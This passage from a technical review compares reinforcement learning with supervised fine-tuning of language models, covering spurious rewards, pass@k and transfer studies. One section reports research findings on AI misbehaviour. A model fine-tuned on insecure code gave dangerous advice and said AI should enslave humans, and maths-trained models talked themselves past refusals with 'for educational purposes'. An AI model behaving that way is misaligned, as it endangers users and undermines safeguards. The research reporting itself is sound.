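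When Kiegeland and Kreutzer both pretrained and fine-tuned a model on the talks, the gains were again small. The score rose from 34.12 to 34.24 with the BLEU reward and to 34.68 with minimum risk training. The constant reward raised it by only 0.01 points, to 34.13, compared with the 0.41-point gain that Choshen and colleagues had found. Small gains seem typical of RL in translation when the fine-tuning text resembles the pretraining text, but the constant reward's success may have depended on details of Choshen and colleagues' setup.

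### When sharpening is the goal

A peakier model isn't necessarily a worse one. Huszár had argued in 2015 that maximum likelihood makes generators too unselective. He assumed that a reader judges a generated text by how surprising it would be as something a person wrote, which he measured as $-\log q(y)$, where $q$ is the distribution of human text. A model could minimise this surprise by always producing the single likeliest text. To keep some variety, he added a bonus for entropy, $H(p_\theta)$, and the result is the reverse KL divergence:

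$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[\log q(y)] - H(p_\theta) = \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$$

Reverse KL is mode-seeking, so a model trained with it that is too weak to match human text would drop some good texts rather than produce strange ones. On this view, the strange outputs that researchers blamed on exposure bias could come from the maximum-likelihood loss itself, and a better loss would somewhat reduce variety.

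Huszár did not think reverse KL was practical to train on, because the data are only a sample of human text and any sentence missing from the sample would have a probability of zero and an infinite loss. He suggested approximating it with a form of adversarial training. RL avoids this difficulty because a metric or a reward model can score sentences that are not in the data.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies the same reasoning to RL fine-tuning. Expected reward contains no term for variety, so a model that maximizes it writes only the highest-scoring output, or a mixture of outputs if several tie. The paper calls this distribution collapse and cites Choshen and colleagues' translation results as an example. It would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration.

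With a KL penalty, the target is instead the starting model reweighted by the reward (see the opening section). Korbak and colleagues interpreted this target as a Bayesian posterior, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for whole sequences of an agent's actions.

Suppose a model solves a maths problem 10% of the time, using one method in 8% of its answers and another in 2%. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. With a penalty of strength $\beta = 0.25$, the target multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^4$, or about 55. The model would then be right 86% of the time, using the first method in 69% of its answers and the second in 17%. Someone who asks once would be much more likely to get a right answer, even though the model could already write all of these answers before training.

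This kind of sharpening needs an informative reward. The peakiness effect raises the probability of whatever the model already tends to write, whereas the target above raises the probability only of outputs that earn a reward, even if they were rare. The two are easy to confuse because both lower the entropy and neither adds an output that the starting model could not produce.

Korbak and colleagues also argued that the choice of target distribution matters more than the use of RL. A method that minimises forward KL to a similar target gave comparable results, while RL without a KL term led to collapse. If they are right, a developer could in principle get the benefit of RL from supervised training on samples from the right distribution. Those samples are hard to obtain when the starting model rarely produces a good answer.

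### Coin flips as rewards

The puzzle of the constant reward reappeared with much larger gains in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). They trained the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, but decided by coin flip whether to reward each answer. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding a plausible wrong answer raised it by 24.1. A constant reward has no effect in GRPO because every answer's reward equals the group average, but coin flips make the rewards differ at random.

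Much of the gain came from writing Python code, which the model already did in 65% of its answers before RL, although it could not run the code. About 61% of those answers were right, a much higher share than among answers without code. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. Forcing the model, before RL, to begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python raised accuracy by 15 points. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random rewards also generally failed to help the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested.

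Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticized *Spurious Rewards* and similar work, arguing that a claimed gain in reasoning from RL should at least exceed what a good prompt achieves without training. The Python experiment suggests that most of the gain from random rewards would fail this test. Shao and colleagues themselves warn in the 2026 revision of their abstract that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

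Correct rewards did more than strengthen this habit. They also increased the use of code at first, but the share of answers using code then fell as the model's plain-language answers improved. Accuracy still rose when answers that mentioned Python earned no reward. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards raised accuracy clearly more than the other rewards, which changed it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. As in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments, the information in the reward mattered most on new material.

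### Why would random rewards help at all?

Shao and colleagues blamed clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With the usual setting, raising the probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit in training. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach that limit, which would be 1.08, but a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Random updates could therefore favour behaviour that was already likely. Without clipping, the researchers saw no reliable improvement, although individual runs sometimes improved or got worse by chance.

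Chen, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same model and found nearly the reverse. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could fall with it, and clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Clipping made entropy fall, and without it entropy rose. Accuracy can evidently improve while a model becomes less certain, so peakiness is not a general explanation for gains from uninformative rewards. On a harder set of training problems, the model's accuracy fluctuated without a clear trend.

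They also reported gains in a Llama model that had been fine-tuned on solutions from a stronger model. Its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the unclipped training became unstable. They explained this by the "damage" that random rewards do. If $n$ of $G$ answers are right, the average damage is:

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so the paper concludes that stronger models benefit more. That conclusion is too strong, because the damage is also 1.75 when only two answers are right. The damage equals the whole push toward right answers that a correct reward would have provided, so coin-flip rewards provide no such push on average, however good the model is. The formula may help explain why training is less erratic for strong models, but not why they improve.

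Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the models' training data included test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains on MATH-500 to contamination and finds no meaningful gain from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the layers of contaminated models and describes a switch from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

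Contamination cannot explain everything, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on synthetic problems with OLMo, a model family with public training data. They compared a version from the end of pretraining with one trained on another 5 billion tokens in mid-training, a stage that uses more carefully selected text. Each version generated a set of answers, the researchers assigned random rewards once, and both versions then trained on the same answers and rewards. They ran each combination 16 times.

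| Answers written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Accuracy in best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical data, so the gain depended on what the model had already learned, not only on the quality of the sampled answers. The later version could also improve by training on answers that another version had written, so training on its own prefixes was not essential.

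However, the best runs make the gains look larger than they usually are. In the second row, the run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, while the gains of all 16 runs add up to only 72. The other 15 runs therefore gained about 0.4 points on average. Picking the best run also requires the right answers, the information that the random reward was meant to exclude. A random walk that occasionally finds a much better setting is evidence about the starting model, but it isn't a dependable way to train one.

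Mao and colleagues found the same dependence on the starting model with correct rewards. Correct rewards produced little improvement in checkpoints from early pretraining. They worked on later pretraining checkpoints, where random rewards remained weak, and on mid-training checkpoints some runs with random rewards also succeeded. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. These results support the older finding that RL depends heavily on what the model has already learned, but they also show that a model's accuracy before RL is a poor measure of how much RL can add.

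### More reliable answers, fewer solvable problems

The reweighted target that Korbak and colleagues described makes right answers more likely on every problem, so a model that matched it would never lose the ability to solve one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL in practice often causes this loss. They compared models before and after RL on maths, programming and visual tasks using pass@k, which allows $k$ attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts before RL than after it.

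A two-problem test shows how both results can be true. Suppose the starting model solves one problem 20% of the time and the other 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. Pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. But in 128 attempts, the starting model would almost certainly solve the first problem and have a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model could solve only the first, so pass@128 falls from 96% to 50%.

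Lucky guesses seem to explain little of the starting models' success. Yue and colleagues checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. In GSM8K, the starting model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had written at least one solution with sound reasoning. They also found that the starting model assigned high probabilities to the RL-trained model's solutions, which suggests it might have written them itself, but they tested this on only two problems.

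The loss also appeared on the training problems, where pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as pass@256 fell. Maximising the reward does not require this trade-off, so the training process must cause it. With eight answers per problem, a model that succeeds 1% of the time gets a right answer in only about 8% of groups. The other groups provide no signal, while updates from easier problems keep changing the parameters and may make the successful approach even rarer. This resembles the exploration problem Choshen and colleagues described, but with whole solutions instead of single words. Sampling 32 answers instead of eight raised pass@k slightly, as this explanation predicts.

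Lower entropy accounts for only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, pass@k improved a little but remained lower than before RL. Adding a small KL penalty during training left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although keeping the model near its start might have been expected to preserve variety.

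SFT had the opposite effect. When DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by its much stronger model R1, the fine-tuned model beat the original at every value of $k$. In this comparison, SFT extended what the model could do, while RL mainly made it more reliable. But the new abilities came from R1, which had itself learned to reason through large-scale RL. The results show that a 7-billion-parameter model gained more from R1's solutions than from a short RL run of its own, but they don't show that RL can't produce new abilities.

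### Longer training

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the RL methods of the time and left open whether more training would overcome the problem. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported in *ProRL* that it could. They trained a small reasoning model for much longer than was usual, on a wider range of tasks, with a KL penalty whose reference model they occasionally reset to the current model. Across many tasks, the trained model outperformed the starting model at every tested value of $k$, and it solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt. Because the training differed in several ways, its length alone may not explain the gains.

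The resets may be important, because each one moves the target. Suppose the right solution to a problem starts with a probability of one in a million, and training reaches the reweighted target with $\beta = 0.25$ before each reset. The probability becomes 0.005% after the first stage, 0.3% after the second and 14% after the third. Each stage only reweights what the model could already write, but together they make a solution that was too rare to see in practice fairly common. Whether to call this sharpening or learning is then mostly a question of words. The main obstacle is at the beginning, when training must sample a one-in-a-million solution.

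An easier problem can help a model get past that obstacle if its solution uses some of the same steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a planned order (a curriculum) can take a model beyond its starting abilities. The choice of update may matter too. Yue and colleagues found little difference among six RL algorithms, but MCPO, which gives more credit to undecided tokens, had its largest lead over GRPO at pass@32.

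These results support only part of the translation-era account. Uninformative rewards can still raise a score, and RL still works best on behaviour that the starting model already produces occasionally. Choshen and colleagues' stricter claim, that the right option must start among the model's two or three most probable, does not hold for larger models and longer runs. In their simulation, a rare word could gain probability only when the model sampled it in that one context. But RL can reinforce a method on problems where a large pretrained model often succeeds, and the model can then apply it to a problem where it rarely used that method before.

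## Does RL fine-tuning really change behaviour where supervised fine-tuning does not?

SFT can improve a model's performance on the trained task, produce gains that transfer to situations the training did not cover, and change behaviour the training was not about. RL transfers better than the most common kind of SFT, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 closed most of that gap by changing the supervised data. However, the best replacement data usually came from a model that had already been trained with RL.

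### The trained task

OpenAI's *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported the comparison that made RL standard practice. It described InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. Human labellers first wrote example answers for SFT. They then ranked several model answers to each prompt, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and PPO trained the SFT model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They also preferred answers from models trained with both SFT and RL to those from models trained with SFT alone.

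This shows that a second stage with more human data helped. The RL models had the same training as the SFT models plus the rankings, so the result doesn't show how much the same labelling effort would have helped if it had gone into more demonstrations.

When the demonstrations are good, SFT improves performance on the trained task about as much as RL does. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's translation experiment, SFT did better than every RL method. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths. RL raised its average score on five maths tests from 42.7 to 50.9. SFT raised it to 50.3 using solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B, and to 51.3 using solutions from the RL-trained model. Any general advantage of RL must therefore lie in transfer or in side effects.

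### Games with changed rules

Hou and colleagues dispute the title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into a formula equal to 24. In a navigation task, it followed directions through real streets. Every prompt stated the rules, and the researchers trained the model on one set of rules and tested it on another. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and the navigation commands were compass directions.

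The researchers first trained the model with some SFT so that it would answer in the right format. From that checkpoint, they continued with either SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows success rates under the changed conditions, except in the first two navigation rows, which show the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Change from training | Before | After RL | After SFT |
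|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | Commands such as "left" | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | Commands such as "left" | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card game, images | Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation, images | Other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

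RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one, but the sizes of the changes vary a great deal. The last row comes from a benchmark of only 18 routes, where SFT's decline was from three routes to two, while RL's rise to 14 is far too large to be chance. In the card game with new values, RL gained only three or four points.

That small gain also depended on letting the model try again. A checking program flagged wrong formulas, and the model could then revise them. Over training runs with the same compute budget, RL raised success under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts per problem but by only 0.48 with one. In the main comparison, each SFT example was a single perfect answer. Chu and colleagues tested whether this mattered by running SFT on flawed attempts that included the checker's messages. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorization is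 fundamental to SFT and does not depend on the data. But this experiment varied only the attempts, and face cards still counted as 10 in every example.

RL also needed a suitable starting point. Without the initial SFT, every RL run on the text card game failed because the base model gave rambling answers that the checker could not grade. RL could not fix a navigation model that SFT had already overfitted to the old commands either.

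### What the failed models had learned

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure and examined the models' errors in the text card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none when the prompt replaced the commands with numbers. In a fake version of the test, where the prompt still asked for numbers but the program accepted only the old commands, the model solved 93% of the puzzles.

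The model could still play Sokoban, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that defined the commands, because that part never changed during training. Teacher forcing doesn't train a model to use an instruction that is the same in every example. RL on the same fixed prompt doesn't directly train it to do so either, so the fixed prompt explains why SFT failed but not why RL did better.

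Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to vary the instructions during training, for instance by giving the four moves random names in each puzzle. The other was to train on written reasoning followed by the answer, instead of the answer alone. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Sokoban, numbered commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, faces count as 5 | Cards, faces count as 11, 12, 13 |
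|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0% | 19% | 23% | 6% |
| SFT, varied instructions | 89% | 9% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT, reasoning | 80% | 28% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT, both | 98% | 40% | 93% | 89% |
| RL | 69% | 10% | 80% | 80% |

The paper attributes much of SFT's apparent failure to fixed prompts, and the first and third columns support this. The last column, which uses the same changed rule as Chu and colleagues, does not. In that column, varied instructions added one point and written reasoning added 80. Besides following the new rule, the model had to do arithmetic with numbers above 10, which it had not practised, and reasoning helped it do so.

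SFT with both remedies beat RL on nearly every test, but the comparison gave SFT an advantage, because Lin and colleagues took the reasoning it trained on from Qwen3-8B after training that model with RL on each task. The RL runs in the comparison began with only ten steps of SFT on this reasoning, and one did badly even on the trained task. Llama-3.1-8B solved 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL and 99% after SFT with both remedies. On card problems with five cards instead of four, the same Llama model did better with RL, at 37% against 23%. The experiment shows that models trained with SFT can follow new rules and handle harder problems, but not that SFT is the better method when both start with the same resources.

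### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Most comparisons give RL and SFT the same problems but unequal amounts of data, because RL samples many answers to each problem and SFT usually gets one. Hou and colleagues corrected for this by running SFT first with one correct answer per problem, then with as many answers as RL had used, including wrong ones. Their RL run used eight sampled answers per problem, about 138,000 in all. After training the models on maths, they tested them on 12 other benchmarks covering science, planning, Chinese exams and everyday reasoning.

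| Training | Number of answers | Average on non-maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.8 |
| RL | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, answers from the RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT, answers from the RL-trained model | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% from the RL-trained model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

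SFT matched RL when both used the same starting model, the same number of answers and about the same computation for the updates. The paper says that the mixed data made SFT better than RL, but the lead is 0.6 points and each score has a standard error of about 0.4. The researchers also trained each model only once, so the true uncertainty is larger. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

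The source of the answers mattered as much as their number. SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B, the stronger model, scored seven points below RL even when the number of answers was the same. SFT matched RL only when it used answers from a model already trained with RL.

Some of the original gap may come from answer format rather than reasoning. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1% on it and 0.8% on a variant called MMLU-Pro+, probably because it often gave answers in a form that the scoring program could not read. The RL-trained model scored 45.7% and 31.8%. These two tests account for about 70% of RL's lead over that model in the 12-test average. On the other ten, the RL-trained model led it by 3.0 points on average, and led the model fine-tuned on the RL-trained model's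 answers by 1.6. Answering in a readable format on unfamiliar tests is a real advantage, but a narrower one than better general reasoning.

About 71% of the answers in the full supervised set were wrong, yet adding these wrong answers to SFT improved transfer. Hou and colleagues suggest that they still contained useful steps. They used two language models to check a sample, and these rated the intermediate steps right or mostly right in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones did not help, with an average of 43.4.

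The researchers think the larger training sets work better because they cover more ways of solving a problem. They used a language model to sort the solutions into 138 methods, such as parity arguments and proof by contradiction. One answer per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 of these methods, and eight answers per problem covered 132. When they trained on a set that left out rare methods, the model's correct answers on MMLU-Pro used such methods 40 times, compared with 108 before. They don't report how much this changed overall accuracy.

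It also proves, for a very simple transformer, that SFT fails on problems that need a method its demonstrations rarely showed, while RL learns all the methods equally. The proof relies on two assumptions that help RL but don't hold in practice. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, so it never has to discover a rare solution by sampling, and the untrained model favours no correct method over another. Yue and colleagues found that RL could lose solutions the starting model occasionally produced, and one reason is that real models start out strongly favouring some methods.

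RL may also gain from ignoring some of its data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, attributes RL's better transfer to the data it learns from and narrows the gap by filtering the examples for SFT. According to Hou and colleagues' summary of the study, RL implicitly selects problems of medium difficulty. GRPO does this by skipping groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. Hou and colleagues' own results fit this account, since SFT transferred better when it used the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved during RL than when it used a larger set that included problems the model had never solved.

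### Training for longer on better solutions

A model can also seem unable to transfer what it learned because its training stopped too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long reasoning written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, maths had improved a lot, but coding and science had gained little and instruction following had got worse, which matched the usual finding. When training continued for eight passes, the scores that had dropped recovered and then rose above the starting level. Answers became very long early in training, with much fruitless exploration, and grew shorter as accuracy recovered.

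The table gives scores after eight passes on different data.

| Training data | Maths (AIME 2024) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same maths, final solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Lower-quality maths solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
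| Reasoning about a number game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on long reasoning about a simple arithmetic game improved a model's performance in science and coding more than training on the final solutions to real maths problems did. Ren and colleagues infer that the model learned general habits, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Weaker models gained much less from the same data and seemed to copy only the length of the reasoning.

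This is strong evidence that SFT can transfer to new subjects. But every model in the table was trained with SFT, so the results don't show how RL would have done from the same starting point. The solutions also came from a Qwen3 model that had been trained with RL, as in the other studies where SFT did well.

Results on repeating training examples conflict. With the number of updates held fixed, Ren and colleagues scored 59.9% on the science test after eight passes over 2,500 examples and 46.8% after one pass over 20,000. Hou and colleagues got worse transfer when they replaced new answers with repeated ones. Long reasoning from a much larger model may take more passes to learn than answers closer to what the student already writes. Either way, a comparison between RL and one pass of SFT is weak evidence about the limits of SFT.

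### Changing the loss instead of the data

Another group of methods keeps the demonstrations and reweights the loss so that SFT behaves more like RL. One of them, called DFT, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token, as Jiang and colleagues explain. Let $p$ be the probability of the reference token. The two updates to its score are:

$$\text{SFT: } 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{DFT: } p\,(1-p)$$

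The second expression is also the average REINFORCE update when the model samples one token after the reference prefix and receives a reward of 1 if the token matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The model samples the matching token with probability $p$, and the update is then $1-p$. DFT is therefore a form of RL with human-written prefixes and a reward for every token.

The change matters most for low-probability tokens. At $p = 0.01$, the SFT update is 0.99 and the DFT update is 0.0099, a hundred times smaller. At $p = 0.5$, the DFT update is half the size of the SFT update. Because low-probability tokens have little effect on DFT training, the model is protected from bad demonstrations but is also slow to learn anything really new. Jiang and colleagues say the method aims to improve generalization. Ren and colleagues point out that the study behind DFT used solutions of uneven quality,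 so part of the benefit may have come from ignoring poor solutions.

A related method, iw-SFT, starts from an inequality. If $p_0$ is the model that wrote the training answers and rewards are never negative, then:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0}\left[\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_0(y)}\, r(y)\right] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0}\left[\left(1 + \log \frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_0(y)}\right) r(y)\right]$$

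Since $z \ge 1 + \log z$, replacing $z$ with the right-hand side gives a lower bound on the RL objective. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, maximising this bound is the same as SFT on the right answers. The bound is exact while the model still equals $p_0$ and loosens as the model moves away from it. If training has raised an answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, its true weight is 4, but its weight in the bound is only 2.39. The method corrects this by giving such answers more weight.

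While DFT gives improbable tokens less weight, *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* recommends giving rare but decisive tokens more, and it cites methods that do this as improving generalisation. Which approach helps probably depends on whether the surprising tokens in the demonstrations are insights or mistakes. Lin and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to SFT for moving away from the starting model. This improved on answers-only SFT, but helped less with changed instructions than varying the prompts did.

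### Behaviour outside the training task

SFT can also have broad effects that nobody trained for. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. These included dangerous advice and statements that AI should enslave humans. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

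The model fine-tuned on insecure code had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code, and this changed its behaviour in conversations about other things. If it had only memorised its examples, it would have written insecure code and otherwise stayed the same. The change was harmful, but it shows that ordinary SFT can generalise from a narrow task.

Ren and colleagues found a less dramatic case. Models trained on long maths reasoning became more willing to answer harmful requests, even though the training data contained nothing about safety. In their reasoning, they justified answering with phrases such as "for educational purposes". Refusals declined much more with written reasoning than without it, so the habit of working through a problem may have helped the models find ways around refusing.

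Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported more welcome effects in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). After they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misconduct fell almost to zero in a test with fictional dilemmas, even though advising is a different task from acting. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well. Training on cases similar to the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits. How far the training carried over therefore depended heavily on the content of the examples.

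People have also blamed RL for effects it did not cause. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a widely read LessWrong post, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept returning to a few favourite answers, even when asked for a random number. The author attributed this to RL from human feedback, but later added a correction because OpenAI had instead used SFT on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had given the highest rating. Narrow, repetitive output therefore doesn't show that a model was trained with RL. However, the ratings acted as a reward that selected which model outputs to copy, so this training wasn't purely imitation of people.

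These cases show that SFT can also have broad effects. None of them compares SFT with RL on the same task, so they don't show that the two methods have the same effects. In direct comparisons, RL causes less of one side effect, the loss of old abilities.

### How much of the difference survives

The direct comparisons differ in how much they held constant.

| Comparison | Same starting model? | Same amount of data? | Same computation? | Result on transfer or preference |
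|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | No, RL continued from the SFT model | No, RL added rankings | No | RL preferred |
| Chu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | RL better |
| Lin and colleagues | Nearly, RL had ten steps of SFT first | No | No | SFT mostly better, with reasoning from an RL-trained model |
| Hou and colleagues, one answer per problem | Yes | Same problems, fewer answers for SFT | No | RL better |
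| Hou and colleagues, equal numbers of answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the updates | Equal with answers from the RL-trained model, RL better with answers from Qwen3-14B |

RL clearly does better when SFT uses only one answer per problem, taken from an outside source and always in the same format. SFT is often run this way, so the difference matters in practice. But SFT can transfer widely when the examples are varied, numerous and suited to the model, so the difference is not a fixed limit of the method. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, similarly argue that SFT can either make new behaviour possible for a model or reshape its existing behaviour, so we can infer little about a method's effect from its name.

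The narrower claim is that RL generates its own suitable training text, while SFT needs someone to supply it. In the experiments where SFT caught up with RL, that text came from an RL-trained model. SFT can pass on much of what such a model learned, but a developer still has to train that model with RL first.

This limits what exposure bias can explain. Hou and colleagues' SFT used teacher forcing throughout and never trained on text sampled from the current model, yet its average on unfamiliar tests was within 0.1 points of RL's. The model therefore did not need to train on fresh prefixes of its own to transfer. But the text that worked came from an RL-trained copy of the same starting model, so its prefixes were probably much closer to the student's own than Qwen3-14B's were. This smaller mismatch could still be part of why it worked.

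## Which part of RL fine-tuning does the work?

SFT caught up with RL when trained on answers with familiar prefixes, but RL had also improved those answers. Experiments that change one thing at a time suggest that different parts of RL produce different benefits. Training a model only on its own correct answers often improves single-attempt accuracy nearly as much as full RL does. Penalising wrong answers mainly preserves the variety of a model's solutions. Training on fresh samples seems to explain why RL erases fewer old abilities. Exposure bias is a poor explanation for this benefit, because the same benefit appears in a network that has no prefixes.

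The table sorts the main methods by where the prefixes come from and what signal the model gets.

| Source of the prefixes | Imitation | Rewards only | Rewards and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed dataset | SFT | GOLD | Offline DPO, SimPO |
| The model itself | On-policy distillation | Rejection sampling | REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO, online DPO |

GOLD weights human text by an estimate of its quality. Rejection sampling keeps only a model's correct answers. DPO and SimPO train on pairs of better and worse answers.

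If exposure bias does much harm, each method in the bottom row of the table should beat the one above it, but the two methods usually differ in more than their prefixes. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between how often a model reaches a useful prefix and how likely it is to choose a good token once there. When a model trains on its own samples, both the prefixes and the tokens it learns to write come from those samples. Suppose a demonstration continues "She closed the door" with "softly", where the model would have written "quietly". SFT has to train the model to prefer "softly", while RL can reward "quietly", which the model already prefers. RL may therefore change the model less, even if the prefix is equally familiar in both cases.

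### Reward weighting on human text

Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, designed a form of RL that never samples from the model. Their method, GOLD, starts from a teacher-forced model and continues training on the same human texts with this gradient:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\; \hat{Q}_t\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

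The factor $p_\theta$ partly corrects for training on text written by a person rather than by the model. A full correction would multiply such factors over all the tokens so far, which would also account for how likely the model was to produce the prefix. Pang and He found that version slow and sensitive to its settings, so they corrected only for the current token. GOLD therefore trains on human prefixes throughout.

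$\hat{Q}_t$ estimates the quality of the text from position $t$ onwards. One version sets it to a constant, which makes the update essentially the same as DFT's. The most successful version sums the probabilities that the original teacher-forced model gives to the next few tokens of the human-written text, so unusual passages get less weight.

The table compares GOLD with an ordinary policy gradient that used BLEU or ROUGE-2 as its reward. The tasks were writing a question about a passage and summarising a news article.

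| Training | Questions (BLEU) | Summaries (ROUGE-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 14.23 | 17.10 |
| Teacher forcing, then policy gradient | 14.55 | 17.35 |
| GOLD, constant reward | 14.96 | 17.16 |
| GOLD, estimated reward | 16.10 | 17.81 |
| GOLD, then policy gradient | 16.38 | 18.14 |

On question generation, GOLD gained 1.87 points without sampling, while the policy gradient gained 0.32. The policy gradient alternated with teacher forcing and used a different reward, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prefixes. GOLD's gain does show that a reward can help a good deal when the prefixes stay the same. GOLD also gained between 0.5 and 1.3 points with transformers, including an increase from 34.64 to 35.45 BLEU in German–English translation.

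Much of the benefit came from making the model more selective. Perplexity on human-written questions rose from 29 to 158 because GOLD gave little weight to tokens that were hard for the model to predict. On the validation set, GOLD beat teacher forcing by 1.9 BLEU points with greedy decoding and by 5.3 when each word was sampled from the 20 most likely. The gap was larger with sampling because teacher forcing had left a good deal of probability on poor words, which greedy decoding mostly avoids.

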